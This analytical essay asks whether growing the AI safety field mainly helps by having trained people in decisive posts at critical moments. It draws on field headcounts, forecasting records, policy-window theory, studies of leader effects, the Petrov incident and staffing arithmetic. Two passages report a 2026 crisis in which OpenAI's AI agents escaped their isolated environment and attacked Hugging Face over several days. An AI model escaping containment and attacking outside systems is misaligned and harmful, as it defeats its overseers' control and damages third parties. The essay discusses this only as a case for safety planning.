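# Having trained safety people in place at critical moments of AI development

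## The claim and what it rests on

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence from causing very large-scale harm. People in the field worry about misuse, where someone uses a powerful system to cause destruction, and about accidents, where a system pursues something its makers never intended. Some also study slower damage that no single party causes, such as a race between companies or states that pushes all of them to take fewer precautions. Much of the work is technical, such as testing what a system can do, looking inside it to see how it reaches its answers, and building controls that keep working even if it misbehaves. The rest is policy, law, advocacy and recruiting more people.

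The field is small. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports growth from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them technical, up from a total of 400 three years earlier. By its count, companies that build AI employ some of these people, including 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Governments employ others, including 75 at the British AI Security Institute (AISI), 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Evaluators, which are organizations outside the developer that test AI systems or investigate incidents, employ a few dozen more, with 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. Charities and university groups account for most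 of the rest.

These figures are guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and they are probably too low for the companies. Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm, found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Glass.ai used a much looser definition of safety work, and three of the four companies still said its number was too low.

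One reason to want a bigger field comes from a simple model in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020). At some point a chief executive, general, diplomat or engineer makes an important decision, and work done beforehand supplies assets that help it go well. More people could add to those assets by producing research results, such as a reliable test for deception in a model, or by writing plans that a government or company can use when it needs one. They could help the public and its leaders understand the situation, or build tools that help rivals verify each other's promises. They could also hold the jobs in which the decisions are made.

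The staffing claim is that a larger AI safety field reduces risk mainly by having trained people in the posts where decisions are made at critical moments. A critical moment is a period of hours to months in which a decision about an AI system could change the risk of very large harm. It may begin with a warning sign, which is an event or test result showing that a system is more dangerous than people assumed. It may also be a crisis, with harm or loss of control already under way. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes a 2026 crisis in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, over multiple days. A third kind is a decisive deployment, the release or internal use of a system whose effects would be hard to reverse. A post is a job whose holder makes, informs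 or can block the decision. Someone is in place if they hold the post when the decision is made, with access to the facts and a way to be heard.

### Five premises

The claim is really a chain of five:

1. A few moments carry much of the risk.
2. Who holds certain posts at those moments changes the decision.
3. Trained people are scarce at those moments, and nobody can produce them on the spot.
4. A larger field fills more of the posts.
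5. The benefit of filling them outweighs what the field achieves by other routes.

People who make the argument tend to defend one or two of these and assume the others.

Whether risk is concentrated in critical moments depends on the kind of risk. The idea fits accidents and misuse, since there was usually a point just before deployment when a more careful person could have stopped. But Dafoe also points to harms like those that followed the combustion engine, including urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, which no one person's better judgement on a particular day would have averted. If AI does its damage that way, there is no critical moment at which safety people could prevent it. Even when there is such a moment, a company that keeps adding and swapping the parts of a system may pass the dangerous point without anyone noticing until well afterwards, too late to put safety people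 in place. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the total risk comes at moments when they could be in place.

Dafoe's example of individuals changing decisions through the posts they held is the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, nearly stopped it. Bernard Baruch, the financier who took it to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. This is decent evidence that individuals shaped the proposal, but much weaker evidence that they could have changed the outcome, because Dafoe also lists espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, American public opinion and the rules of the UN among the things the effort depended on. Better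 advocates might have faced the same obstacles.

The claim that trained safety people are scarce has the most direct support. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in 2026 that the evaluator could not hire enough researchers despite ample money. It had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard. Experience in other fields does not transfer easily either. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals averaging 15 years of experience described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made.

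Bergal (2026), however, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many newcomers, including some university students, do useful work within a year. Bergal funds training programmes at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, and so sees many newcomers, though perhaps more of the successes than the failures. If Bergal is right, nobody needs to start building the field a decade ahead, but a year is still long compared with a critical moment, and a person who starts learning when the warning sign appears will be too late. Comments on the same post raised a more awkward possibility, that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. In that case the shortage of researchers might ease by itself, but there would still be a shortage of people with the standing to tell a chief executive to stop.

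The step from a larger field to more filled posts gets the least argument. It is weaker than it looks, because the field could double in size without changing who holds any of the decisive posts. According to 80,000 Hours, two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, which bring people into AI safety and train them, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 and only around 300 people for everything else. Many of the posts that matter at a critical moment are not research jobs. Employers also report hundreds of applicants for a single opening and hardly any who fit. And companies and ministries, not the field, control the appointments, often with their own rules about citizenship or security clearance.

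### Where the claim came from

The argument grew out of a more modest one. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the Open Philanthropy Project, since renamed Coefficient Giving, would make AI a priority. He put the chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within 20 years at 10% or more. He had technical reasons for thinking that work done so early might still be relevant to the systems eventually built. But he also argued that even if the work proved useless, funding it would increase the number of people, especially technically trained people, thinking about how to reduce the risks, and that this could matter later. In his view, donors are well suited to the slow work of growing a field, and a field needs concrete problems to attract people.

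This supports the idea that expertise takes years to develop, but little else in the argument. It covers neither particular posts nor the idea that risk is concentrated in a few short periods. Karnofsky even expected that once transformative AI was close, many people would be intensely aware of the dangers and would work to limit them. If so, the help of people who came early is worth less, unless the latecomers are too inexperienced to be useful.

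Dafoe's 2020 essay comes much closer. It is mainly about research on AI governance, and Dafoe estimates that about 80% of the value of such research lies outside the written answers, in the expertise, reputations, connections and trained juniors it leaves behind. Dafoe thinks any attempt to write a plan for international control of AI many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail, because too much depends on details nobody can foresee. But people can build competence and credibility so that when the time comes they are "in position and ready to formulate a plan". Dafoe draws three requirements from the nuclear case, which together nearly define being in place: experts must be at hand on a wide range of issues, able to adapt what they know to the problem in front of them, and trusted by those with power in the room. But Dafoe does not claim that the risk is concentrated. He recommends a broad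 portfolio of expertise because it is uncertain where the risk lies, and that is hard to reconcile with staffing a short list of posts.

The case for concentration came later, on the forums where safety researchers write. By 2025 some of them were using "crunch time" for the short period in which they expect most of the decisive safety work to fall, and one version of the argument set out its steps:

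- The systems that could cause a catastrophe if a company deployed them carelessly do not exist yet, so today's experiments rely on poor stand-ins.
- About 90% of the real work will fall between the training of the first such system and the company's first internal use of it.
- Safety researchers' hours will then be extremely scarce. Delay may cost a billion dollars of revenue a day, rivals will be racing, and the company may employ far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has now.
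- It is therefore worth spending months beforehand to save days, or even hours, in that period.
- Present research is worth doing as practice. Researchers learn which technique to try first, build tools they can use again, and find out who is good at what.

The 90% is an assumption, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on it. If it is roughly right, the risk is concentrated at certain times and trained people are scarce then, which is more than Karnofsky or Dafoe established. But those people are doing experiments while somebody else decides whether to deploy, and the argument doesn't explain how they would influence that person. It also weakens the hope that a larger field would fill more posts, because if it is right, most of the field will be outside the company when the work has to be done. The natural conclusion is to get people inside beforehand, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood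 Research, a research group, has argued that as few as ten could be worth having there.

Other researchers objected that practice on weak stand-ins can mislead. They argued that people learn too much from poor experiments, unlike an ideal reasoner, who would give them little weight and be no worse off. People would then enter crunch time with confident but mistaken ideas, which could slow them down or make them miss a fatal problem. The argument's defender accepted this for junior researchers, who hear their seniors' caveats as routine modesty, but thought that experienced people knew to draw only rough lessons. The critic doubted even that, because the rough lessons are also wrong if an experiment does not measure what its designers think it does.

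This matters for staffing at least as much as for research, because the staffing claim assumes that training on today's systems carries over to the systems that cause the emergency. If it doesn't, officials may have learned the wrong signs of danger, and people will listen to them because they were trained.

### Other ways a larger field could help

Even if the first four premises hold, the same people might do more good elsewhere, and several people who want a larger field think they would.

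Bergal is one of them, in a sense. Bergal argues in the post that many recent hires at places like METR, AISI and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help to start organisations that recruit and train others, and would have more impact that way. The evidence includes two surveys of what drew people into the field. Someone who recruits one equally good person for life has nearly doubled the contribution of their own career. Yet a critical decision might be made at several of those employers, and following the advice would take people out of jobs there now in the hope of filling more of them later. That makes sense only if the critical moments are a few years off. Bergal's answer is that training is quick enough to be worthwhile even on short timelines.

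A commenter on the post went further and argued that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. In the commenter's view, most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI, how high the stakes are and what might reduce the risk. The commenter also attributed another large share to building tools or using AI systems that could help nations, companies or politicians coordinate, and called the prospect that most recent recruits would not end up working at AI companies a plus.

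That last remark goes beyond priorities to a worry, raised elsewhere in the thread, that a company's incentives push its employees towards building more powerful systems or becoming more powerful themselves. If that is right, filling some of the posts on any list would do harm. Another participant pointed to career data from MATS, a large research training programme, which has about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a job advancing AI's abilities. The data are reassuring about where trainees go, but they do not show how a safety job inside a company affects its holder's judgement, or whether the work mainly helps the company move faster. The objection has little force against posts in government or at evaluators, where the incentives are different.

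Research on policymaking offers another rival to this claim, that having a plan ready matters more than having people in place. The political scientist John Kingdon, studying US federal politics in 1984, found that major change needs three things at once: attention to a problem, a workable solution, and politicians with a motive to choose it. They coincide only briefly, in what Kingdon called a policy window. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) explains that attention shifts quickly between issues, while a serious proposal takes years or decades to develop and to become acceptable to enough people. By the time the window opens, it is too late to start drafting. The economist Milton Friedman similarly argued that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are lying around. On this account, a larger field should assign its extra people to writing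 and testing proposals, and worry less about who holds which positions.

The usual reply is that a plan needs someone present to advance it. Kingdon thought so too. The policy entrepreneurs in his theory "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", as quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues go further in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, saying that without these entrepreneurs, problems, solutions and politics would not come together at all.

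The reply is right but incomplete, because these carriers need not hold a decisive post. Petridou and Sparf's examples include elected and unelected officials, interest groups and ordinary engaged citizens. Their presence also doesn't guarantee much. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, which suggests that the outcome depends mostly on circumstances they don't control. Cairney adds that later studies found individuals had more influence in smaller settings, such as local governments and small countries. A deployment decision inside one company is arguably a small setting in this sense, and a national response to an AI disaster is not. If so, the case for having trained safety people in place is stronger for the company decision than for the national response.

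Kingdon holds that a proposal must exist before the window opens, while Dafoe holds that a plan written years ahead will almost certainly fail. They may be talking about different things, because specialists continually revise the proposals Kingdon describes until the window opens, and this revision does much to make them usable. Continual revision could probably keep a procedure for pausing a deployment usable for years, but probably not a treaty between nuclear powers. In both cases the plan and the person are worth more together than apart, so the word "mainly" in the staffing claim is hard to defend as a general truth. It is easier to defend where a usable plan already exists and nobody with access is ready to argue for it.

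Having a carrier in place also doesn't guarantee a good decision. One case Petridou and colleagues cite is the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks, when George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate to argue that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and ties to Al-Qaeda. They held the decisive posts, and the United States went on to invade Iraq.

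## Choosing the moments and the posts

A plan to have trained people in place starts with a list of moments, because a post matters only through the decisions that reach it. "Get more safety people into AI companies" is too vague to act on. "Have someone who understands the tests in the room when this company decides whether its own engineers may use the next model" is specific enough that somebody can later check whether it happened. For each kind of critical moment, a planner needs to know four things:

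| Moment | What someone must decide | Who usually decides | Time available | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Whether to believe the result, whether to stop training or using the system, and whom to tell | The safety team decides whether to raise it, and the chief executive whether to stop | Days to months, with no deadline unless someone sets one | How the test works, how it can mislead, and what the system could do outside it |
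| Crisis | Whether to shut the system down or cut its access, whom to warn, and when to ask for help | Engineers and security staff on duty, then the chief executive, then ministers and security agencies if harm spreads | Minutes to days | Where the system is running, what it can reach, how to cut it off, and who has the legal power to order it |
| Decisive deployment | Whether to release the system or use it internally, on what conditions, and how to withdraw it | The chief executive and anyone whose approval the company requires, plus any government able to block it | Weeks for a planned release, less if a rival moves first | What the safety tests covered and missed, how well the safeguards hold, and which effects nobody could undo |

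Warning signs are easy to ignore because nothing forces people to act on them. METR published something close to one on November 5, 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Since a finding like that has no deadline, someone has to tie it to a decision that does, such as whether to start the next training run. A safety person can do that without any formal power over the decision.

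In a crisis, whoever is on duty makes the first decisions. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted for days, long enough for senior people to step in, but a faster incident might be over before a chief executive can be reached. The posts to fill are therefore more junior than most people would guess, and they have to be covered at night.

A deployment is easier to prepare for, at least when it is a public release with a launch date. Internal use is harder to prepare for, because a company can start using a model in its own research without telling anyone outside. A government can also reverse a company's decision to deploy, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

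### How far ahead anyone can see

The kinds of decisions are fairly predictable, because companies train models, test them, use them internally and sell them, and somebody approves each step. The dates are much harder to predict, as shown by the forecasting record of the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team with no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

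This was a big change. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the superhuman researcher soonest of the group, had previously given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a chance of under 4% that a speed-up that large would happen by November. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in that August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

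The longer record is just as unsteady. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, 2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave even odds of artificial general intelligence, defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's date was about 2070 in 2018, 2027 by the end of 2022, and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and then to 2035. A few months later, both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Within about 18 months, then, two people who forecast this for a living had moved their dates years later and partly back again.

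The latest forecast could be wrong too. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than these forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing. He bases this on internal data from OpenAI and Google. But METR measured Anthropic, and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has released less. Recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. Only company leaders had mostly expected too much, and only slightly.

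Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and the lesson he draws for planning seems right. A plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback if things take longer. For staffing, this means filling some posts now with people who are already competent, while continuing to train others for later. Someone who began a three-year doctorate in January 2026, relying on a median of 2030, would finish after the date by which the same forecasters now expect the superhuman researcher. Such a doctorate can still be worthwhile, but it would be a mistake to plan on doctorates alone.

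### Whether there is a moment at all

Another objection is that there may be no crunch time to prepare for. A system that changes piece by piece can pass the dangerous point unnoticed, because each change is too small to trigger a serious review.

Mowshowitz similarly accepts that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has no exact starting moment, and that people's ability to change course will probably disappear gradually. But he still finds it useful to speak of a point at which the process has clearly begun and a point of no return.

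The better reply is that decisions happen on particular days, even when a danger has no clear starting date. Someone chooses when to give AI agents access to the computers that train new models, when to stop requiring a human to check the agents' code, and when to begin a training run. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. That decision could have a date and a person responsible for it without a sharp threshold in the technology.

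This reply is correct but doesn't help a planner much by itself. If the relevant decisions are hundreds of small ones, most will never reach anyone in a listed post, because an engineer will approve each change after correctly judging it minor. A company can deal with this by creating moments on purpose. It can require a full review every few months, however small the changes have been, or whenever some measure passes a level chosen beforehand. Suitable measures may already exist. Lifland and colleagues mention a graph from Anthropic of the share of its research and development tasks at different levels of automation. A company could promise that when the share at the highest level passes a certain point, named people will meet and decide whether to continue.

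If change really is gradual, the person who sets those levels has one of the most important posts, and makes that decision early, in what looks like a quiet period. Safety people would also need to be there continuously, because gradual change has no starting point at which to call them in.

### Several companies, several governments

Where the critical moments will happen is almost as uncertain as when. The evidence behind the November forecast came mainly from one company, and Naam's evidence from two others points towards slower progress. A plan that puts all the safety people in today's leading company depends on that company staying ahead.

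Whether to spread trained people across companies depends on how likely each company is to face the decisive choice. As an invented example, suppose that one of four companies will face it, each equally likely, and that a trained person there has a 30% chance of getting a bad decision changed. Placing one person at each company gives a 30% chance overall. Placing all four at one company gives only 19%, because four people acting independently have a 76% chance of changing the decision but only a 25% chance of being at the right company. If one company instead has a 50% chance of facing the choice, placing all four there gives 38%, which is better than spreading them out.

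But that last figure assumes the four act independently, and colleagues rarely do. The same boss can overrule them all, and they may all lack the same test result. If they succeed or fail together, the 38% falls to 15%. So there is a reasonable case for putting two or three people in a clear front-runner, preferably in different parts of it, but only a weak case for putting everyone there.

Some forum writers worry less about this. They point out that safety researchers at rival companies know each other and want similar things, and that companies have more reason to share safety research than other research, so people in one place may be able to help in another. That is plausible for research, but on the day of a decision the important facts are likely to be confidential. Anthropic, for example, kept the most important evidence out of METR's published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish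 explained that the evidence was proprietary and could help competitors.

Governments belong on the list of places that need trained safety people, whether or not AI development slows down. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their forecast, but they argue for one, ideally a pause across the industry followed by an international agreement. If that happens, many of the decisive choices will move from companies to officials and negotiators in several countries, who will have to decide what counts as a pause and how to verify it. If it doesn't, governments will still have to deal with the risk of theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. Security agencies would then need their own people who understand what was stolen, because a company's safety team can't do the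 agencies' job.

### Finding out how much influence a post has

Job titles are poor evidence of influence. A "head of safety" may learn about a release from the press, while a security engineer without a senior title can switch a system off. Rating each post's influence on a five-level scale is more useful. Each kind of moment needs a separate rating, because the same person may be able to stop everything in a crisis but only comment on a release.

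| Level | Position of the holder | What happened when the holder last objected |
|---|---|---|
| Not informed | Hears about the decision afterwards | They had no chance to object in time |
| Informed | Knows the facts beforehand, but nobody asks for a view | Nobody had to answer, and nothing changed |
| Consulted | Gives a view before the decision | They got an answer and perhaps a concession, and the decision went ahead |
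| Must sign | The decision waits for the holder's agreement | The date slipped until they agreed, or someone senior overruled them and took responsibility |
| Can stop | Can refuse, and the refusal holds | The company or government did not go ahead |

The last column is the practical test of a post's real level, which can differ from the level given in an organisation chart or written policy. The test is to ask what happened the last time the post's holder objected to something that other people wanted. Both the holder and the person they objected to are worth asking, because each has reasons to exaggerate. Their accounts can then be checked by comparing the date of the objection with the date of the decision.

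If nobody can remember the holder of a post objecting, the holder may have had nothing to object to, or may have thought that objecting was pointless or dangerous. The post's level is then unknown, whatever powers it has on paper. A successful objection doesn't prove much if it was easy to accept, since a manager who agrees to reword a document may still refuse to delay a launch. What happens to the holder afterwards matters as much as the decision. Someone who stopped a release and lost the job a month later had the power to stop that release, but the next holder may not dare to use that power.

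METR's position at Anthropic shows why the level can be hard to settle. Its researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company, and Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. METR is still at the "informed" level, or perhaps "consulted", because the access depends on company policy and Anthropic controlled what evidence the public saw. If a company can lower a post's level whenever it likes, planners shouldn't count on that post when the company is under pressure.

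Trained people need not all hold out for a job with the authority to stop things. There are few such jobs, and they usually go to people whom a chief executive or minister has trusted for years. A post in which they are only consulted may be the best one available, and it can lead to something better. But ten people in such posts still lack the authority to stop a release, and counting only how many people have been placed hides that difference.

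### Evidence that the person matters

Training safety people and placing them in key posts is wasted effort if anyone else in those posts would have made the same decisions. There is little direct evidence on whether this is true in AI, but economists have studied the question in other fields.

It is hard to measure a leader's effect because leaders usually change for a reason. If a country replaces its leader during a slump and then recovers, the recovery may have had nothing to do with the new leader. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) compares economic growth in the five years before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of those deaths was essentially random, which avoids the problem.

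"Do Leaders Matter?" finds that after a leader died in office, the country's economic growth changed by more than it normally does. The test counts changes in either direction because a good leader may follow a bad one or the reverse, and the average change was in fact almost exactly zero. The paper estimates that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which is a lot. The effect disappeared, as it should, when the analysis was rerun as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier.

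The effect depended heavily on the leader's freedom to act. It was about 2.1 points for autocrats, while Jones and Olken could not detect one in democracies. Among autocrats, it was strong where there were no political parties and absent where parties existed. This is the best evidence for ranking posts by real influence. An AI company's chief executive probably has more freedom inside the company than a president has in a democracy, though investors and rivals limit it. A safety adviser has far less freedom, so there is no reason to expect an effect on the scale of 1.5 points from one.

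People well below the top can matter too. Russian procurement officials buy goods for schools, hospitals and ministries under central rules. They normally earn a flat salary, and for standard goods their task is to pay as little as the rules allow. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, studied 16 million of these purchases, using the text of the contracts to compare prices for near-identical items. Many officials worked with several organisations, and many organisations with several officials, so the economists could separate the officials' effect on prices from the organisations'. When an organisation switched to a more effective official, the prices it paid dropped sharply.

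Officials and the organisations they bought for together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, with each responsible for about half of that. Best and colleagues estimate that raising the worst quarter of buyers to the 75th percentile would cut spending by about 12%, or $10 billion a year. So people in modest jobs can make a large difference even when rules seem to leave them little discretion. But the organisation matters about as much, so moving an able person into a bad one fixes only part of the problem.

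Changing a rule can sometimes make up for ineffective officials. Russia had a rule that paid winning bidders only 85% of their bid if they supplied foreign goods. Best and colleagues found that it reduced prices by 12% where the least effective quarter of officials applied it and by only 0.7% where the most effective quarter did. The rule drew in local bidders whom bad officials had been putting off. That mechanism is specific to auctions, but changing rules can probably make up for weak staff in AI as well. Where nobody good can fill a post in time, it may be better to change the rule, for example so that a release stays on hold unless someone approves it.

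The finding that individuals differ, and that their authority and organisation affect how much those differences matter, seems likely to hold in most places where people make decisions, including at critical moments in AI. The sizes of the effects do not carry over, because national leaders affect growth through years of policy and procurement officials make the same kind of purchase repeatedly, while the person at a critical moment may get one decision, with no practice and poor information. War is the closest thing to a rare catastrophe in either study. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but they might have missed a real effect because wars are so rare.

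Nor does either study test whether training makes the difference. The holder of a post may also matter a great deal without anyone knowing whom to choose. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual national leaders to growth and found that few were statistically significant, so it is hard to tell which leaders are good for growth. If leaders are hard to judge even with years of national statistics, an employer choosing between two applicants for a safety post should be modest about its judgement.

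### The right person by chance

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a person in the right post at a critical moment, though his case is awkward for planners. On September 26, 1983, he was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's satellite warning system when the system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by up to four more. Against protocol, he treated the reports as a false alarm and waited for confirmation, which never came. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning.

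Petrov had no say over whether to launch missiles. His job was to watch satellite data and report attacks to his superiors, and he mattered because he controlled what they heard. The five levels describe power over a decision, so they would not capture his importance. A list of posts for AI should therefore include any post, however junior, whose holder writes the first account of a test result or an incident.

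Experts disagree about whether Petrov prevented a war. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear strategy, thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear security scholar, counts at least three layers of assessment above Petrov's command centre, and argues that the Soviet Union would have fired only after nuclear explosions on its territory. If Podvig is right, another officer could have wrongly reported an attack that night without starting a war.

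Petrov said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who would have followed instructions and reported a launch, and he credited his civilian training for his own decision not to. This is one man's recollection, given 30 years later, but it illustrates the staffing claim. The Soviet military had foreseen this kind of moment, and Petrov had practiced for it in simulations, but nobody had arranged for someone with his background to be on duty when it came.

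A planner could have prepared officers for the false alarm Petrov faced without knowing its date. Petrov said he doubted the alarm because he had heard that a real American strike would be all-out, and the system reported only five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The planner could have taught every officer on the rota these reasons for doubt, though that might not have been enough, since Petrov also said he was never sure he was right. Because no one knows in advance which shift will face the critical moment, a post that is staffed day and night needs trained people on every shift.

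His superiors first praised him and promised him a reward, then reprimanded him for failing to write up the incident in the war diary. The army moved him to a less sensitive post. He never received the reward, and he believed this was because rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system. Colleagues who learned how he was treated would have had good reason to report the next warning, even if they doubted it.

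## How many people are needed, and how early

A planner who doesn't know when a critical moment will come has to plan for turnover. Suppose the list has 40 posts, with six at each of four AI companies, six in each of two governments and four at evaluators. Suppose also that people stay in a post for 24 months on average, and that each post stays empty for six months after someone leaves. Each post is then filled for 24 of every 30 months, so coverage, the share of posts held by a trained person on a given date, averages 80%. On a typical day, eight posts are empty. Each post needs a new person every 30 months, so the 40 posts together need 16 hires a year.

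Other assumptions about the stay and the gap give these results:

| Average stay | Gap between holders | Coverage | Hires a year | Chance that three particular posts all have holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 months | 80% | 16 | 51% |
| 24 months | 2 months | 92% | 18 | 79% |
| 36 months | 6 months | 86% | 11 | 63% |
| 36 months | 2 months | 95% | 13 | 85% |

The last column matters because one decision often needs several people. In a crisis, these might be an engineer who can cut the system off, a tester who knows what it can do, and an adviser the chief executive will believe. With 80% coverage, all three would be present only about half the time, even if vacancies were independent.

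Cutting the gap to two months raises coverage more than keeping people for an extra year, but it takes about seven more hires a year and is probably out of reach for government posts that need a security clearance. The comparison also ignores the time a new hire needs to learn the job. If that takes three months (another assumption), useful coverage in the original case is only 21/30, or 70%. Shortening the gap raises it to 81% and lengthening the stay raises it to 79%, so the two options are nearly equal. If the employer can afford a few months' extra salary, it is better to have the successor start three months before the current holder leaves, which removes the gap and lets the successor learn the job before taking over.

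Forty people are too few if some posts must be staffed at all hours, which takes about five people per post. If eight of the 40 posts are like that, the total rises to 72 jobs and 29 hires a year. That is still far fewer than the roughly 2,300 people whom Kairos and Constellation expect fellowships to train in 2026. Even if only one graduate in 20 suited such a post and wanted it, 580 graduates a year would be enough. For a list of this length, the fellowships' focus on research is more likely to be the obstacle than the number of graduates.

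### What a larger field adds

If each person in the field has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able and willing to take a particular post when it opens, the chance that somebody fills it is very nearly 1 - exp(-N/1000), where N is the number of people in the field. That chance is 63% for a field of 1,000, 86% for 2,000 and 98% for 4,000. Each new recruit adds less as the field grows. One more recruit to a field of 4,000 raises the chance about a twentieth as much as one more recruit to a field of 1,000.

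The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. Some posts need a rare combination, such as someone who understands model testing, has the right citizenship and already has a minister's trust. If the chance per person is one in 10,000, fields of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 people would have a 10%, 18% and 33% chance of filling the post, so growing the field still helps, and each doubling nearly doubles the chance. But helping a few chosen people gain the qualifications they lack would probably take fewer resources than waiting for a larger field to include someone who has them all.

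Filling a post may achieve nothing if the holder learns the facts too late or is ignored. Suppose a post is filled with probability 0.8, the holder learns the facts in time with probability 0.5, and the people in charge act on the holder's advice with probability 0.3. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.12. Filling every post would alone raise it to 0.15. Either doubling the chance that the advice is acted on or making sure that every holder learns the facts in time would alone raise it to 0.24.

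By the formula above, a field of about 1,600 people gives 80% coverage. Adding another 2,400 people would raise the overall chance from 12% to just under 15%. The chance would rise by the same amount if decision-makers heeded the advice 37% of the time instead of 30%.

These numbers are invented, so they can't show that growing the field is a bad investment, but they illustrate how the return depends on the share of posts that already have trained holders. If only one post in five had one, the overall chance would be 3%, and filling the rest would raise it to 15%. Where most posts already have trained holders, money would probably do more to increase those people's access and authority than to grow the field. A planner should therefore find out how many posts are covered before spending money on growth.

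A fair argument for growth is that the three probabilities aren't separate, which the multiplication leaves out. A larger field contains more senior people, who are more likely to hear of a problem early and to be believed, and it may also make politicians and the public more willing to take a warning seriously. But this is mostly an argument for producing respected people, which takes longer than a fellowship, and the effect on public opinion has nothing to do with filling posts.

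### The people there are now

The 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 three years earlier, implies growth of about 40% a year. At that rate, the field would reach 4,000 in mid-2029.

The 2025 count is hard to reconcile with the figures for one training programme. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If both figures were right and used the same definition, almost the whole field would have taken a BlueDot course. More likely, BlueDot's figure includes many jobs that the 2025 count left out, and the field has also grown since. This matters for the argument about growth because, under the assumed formula, doubling the field from 1,100 to 2,200 people raises the chance of filling a post from 67% to 89%. If the field is already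 larger than 1,100, some of that gain has already been made, and it isn't clear how much is left.

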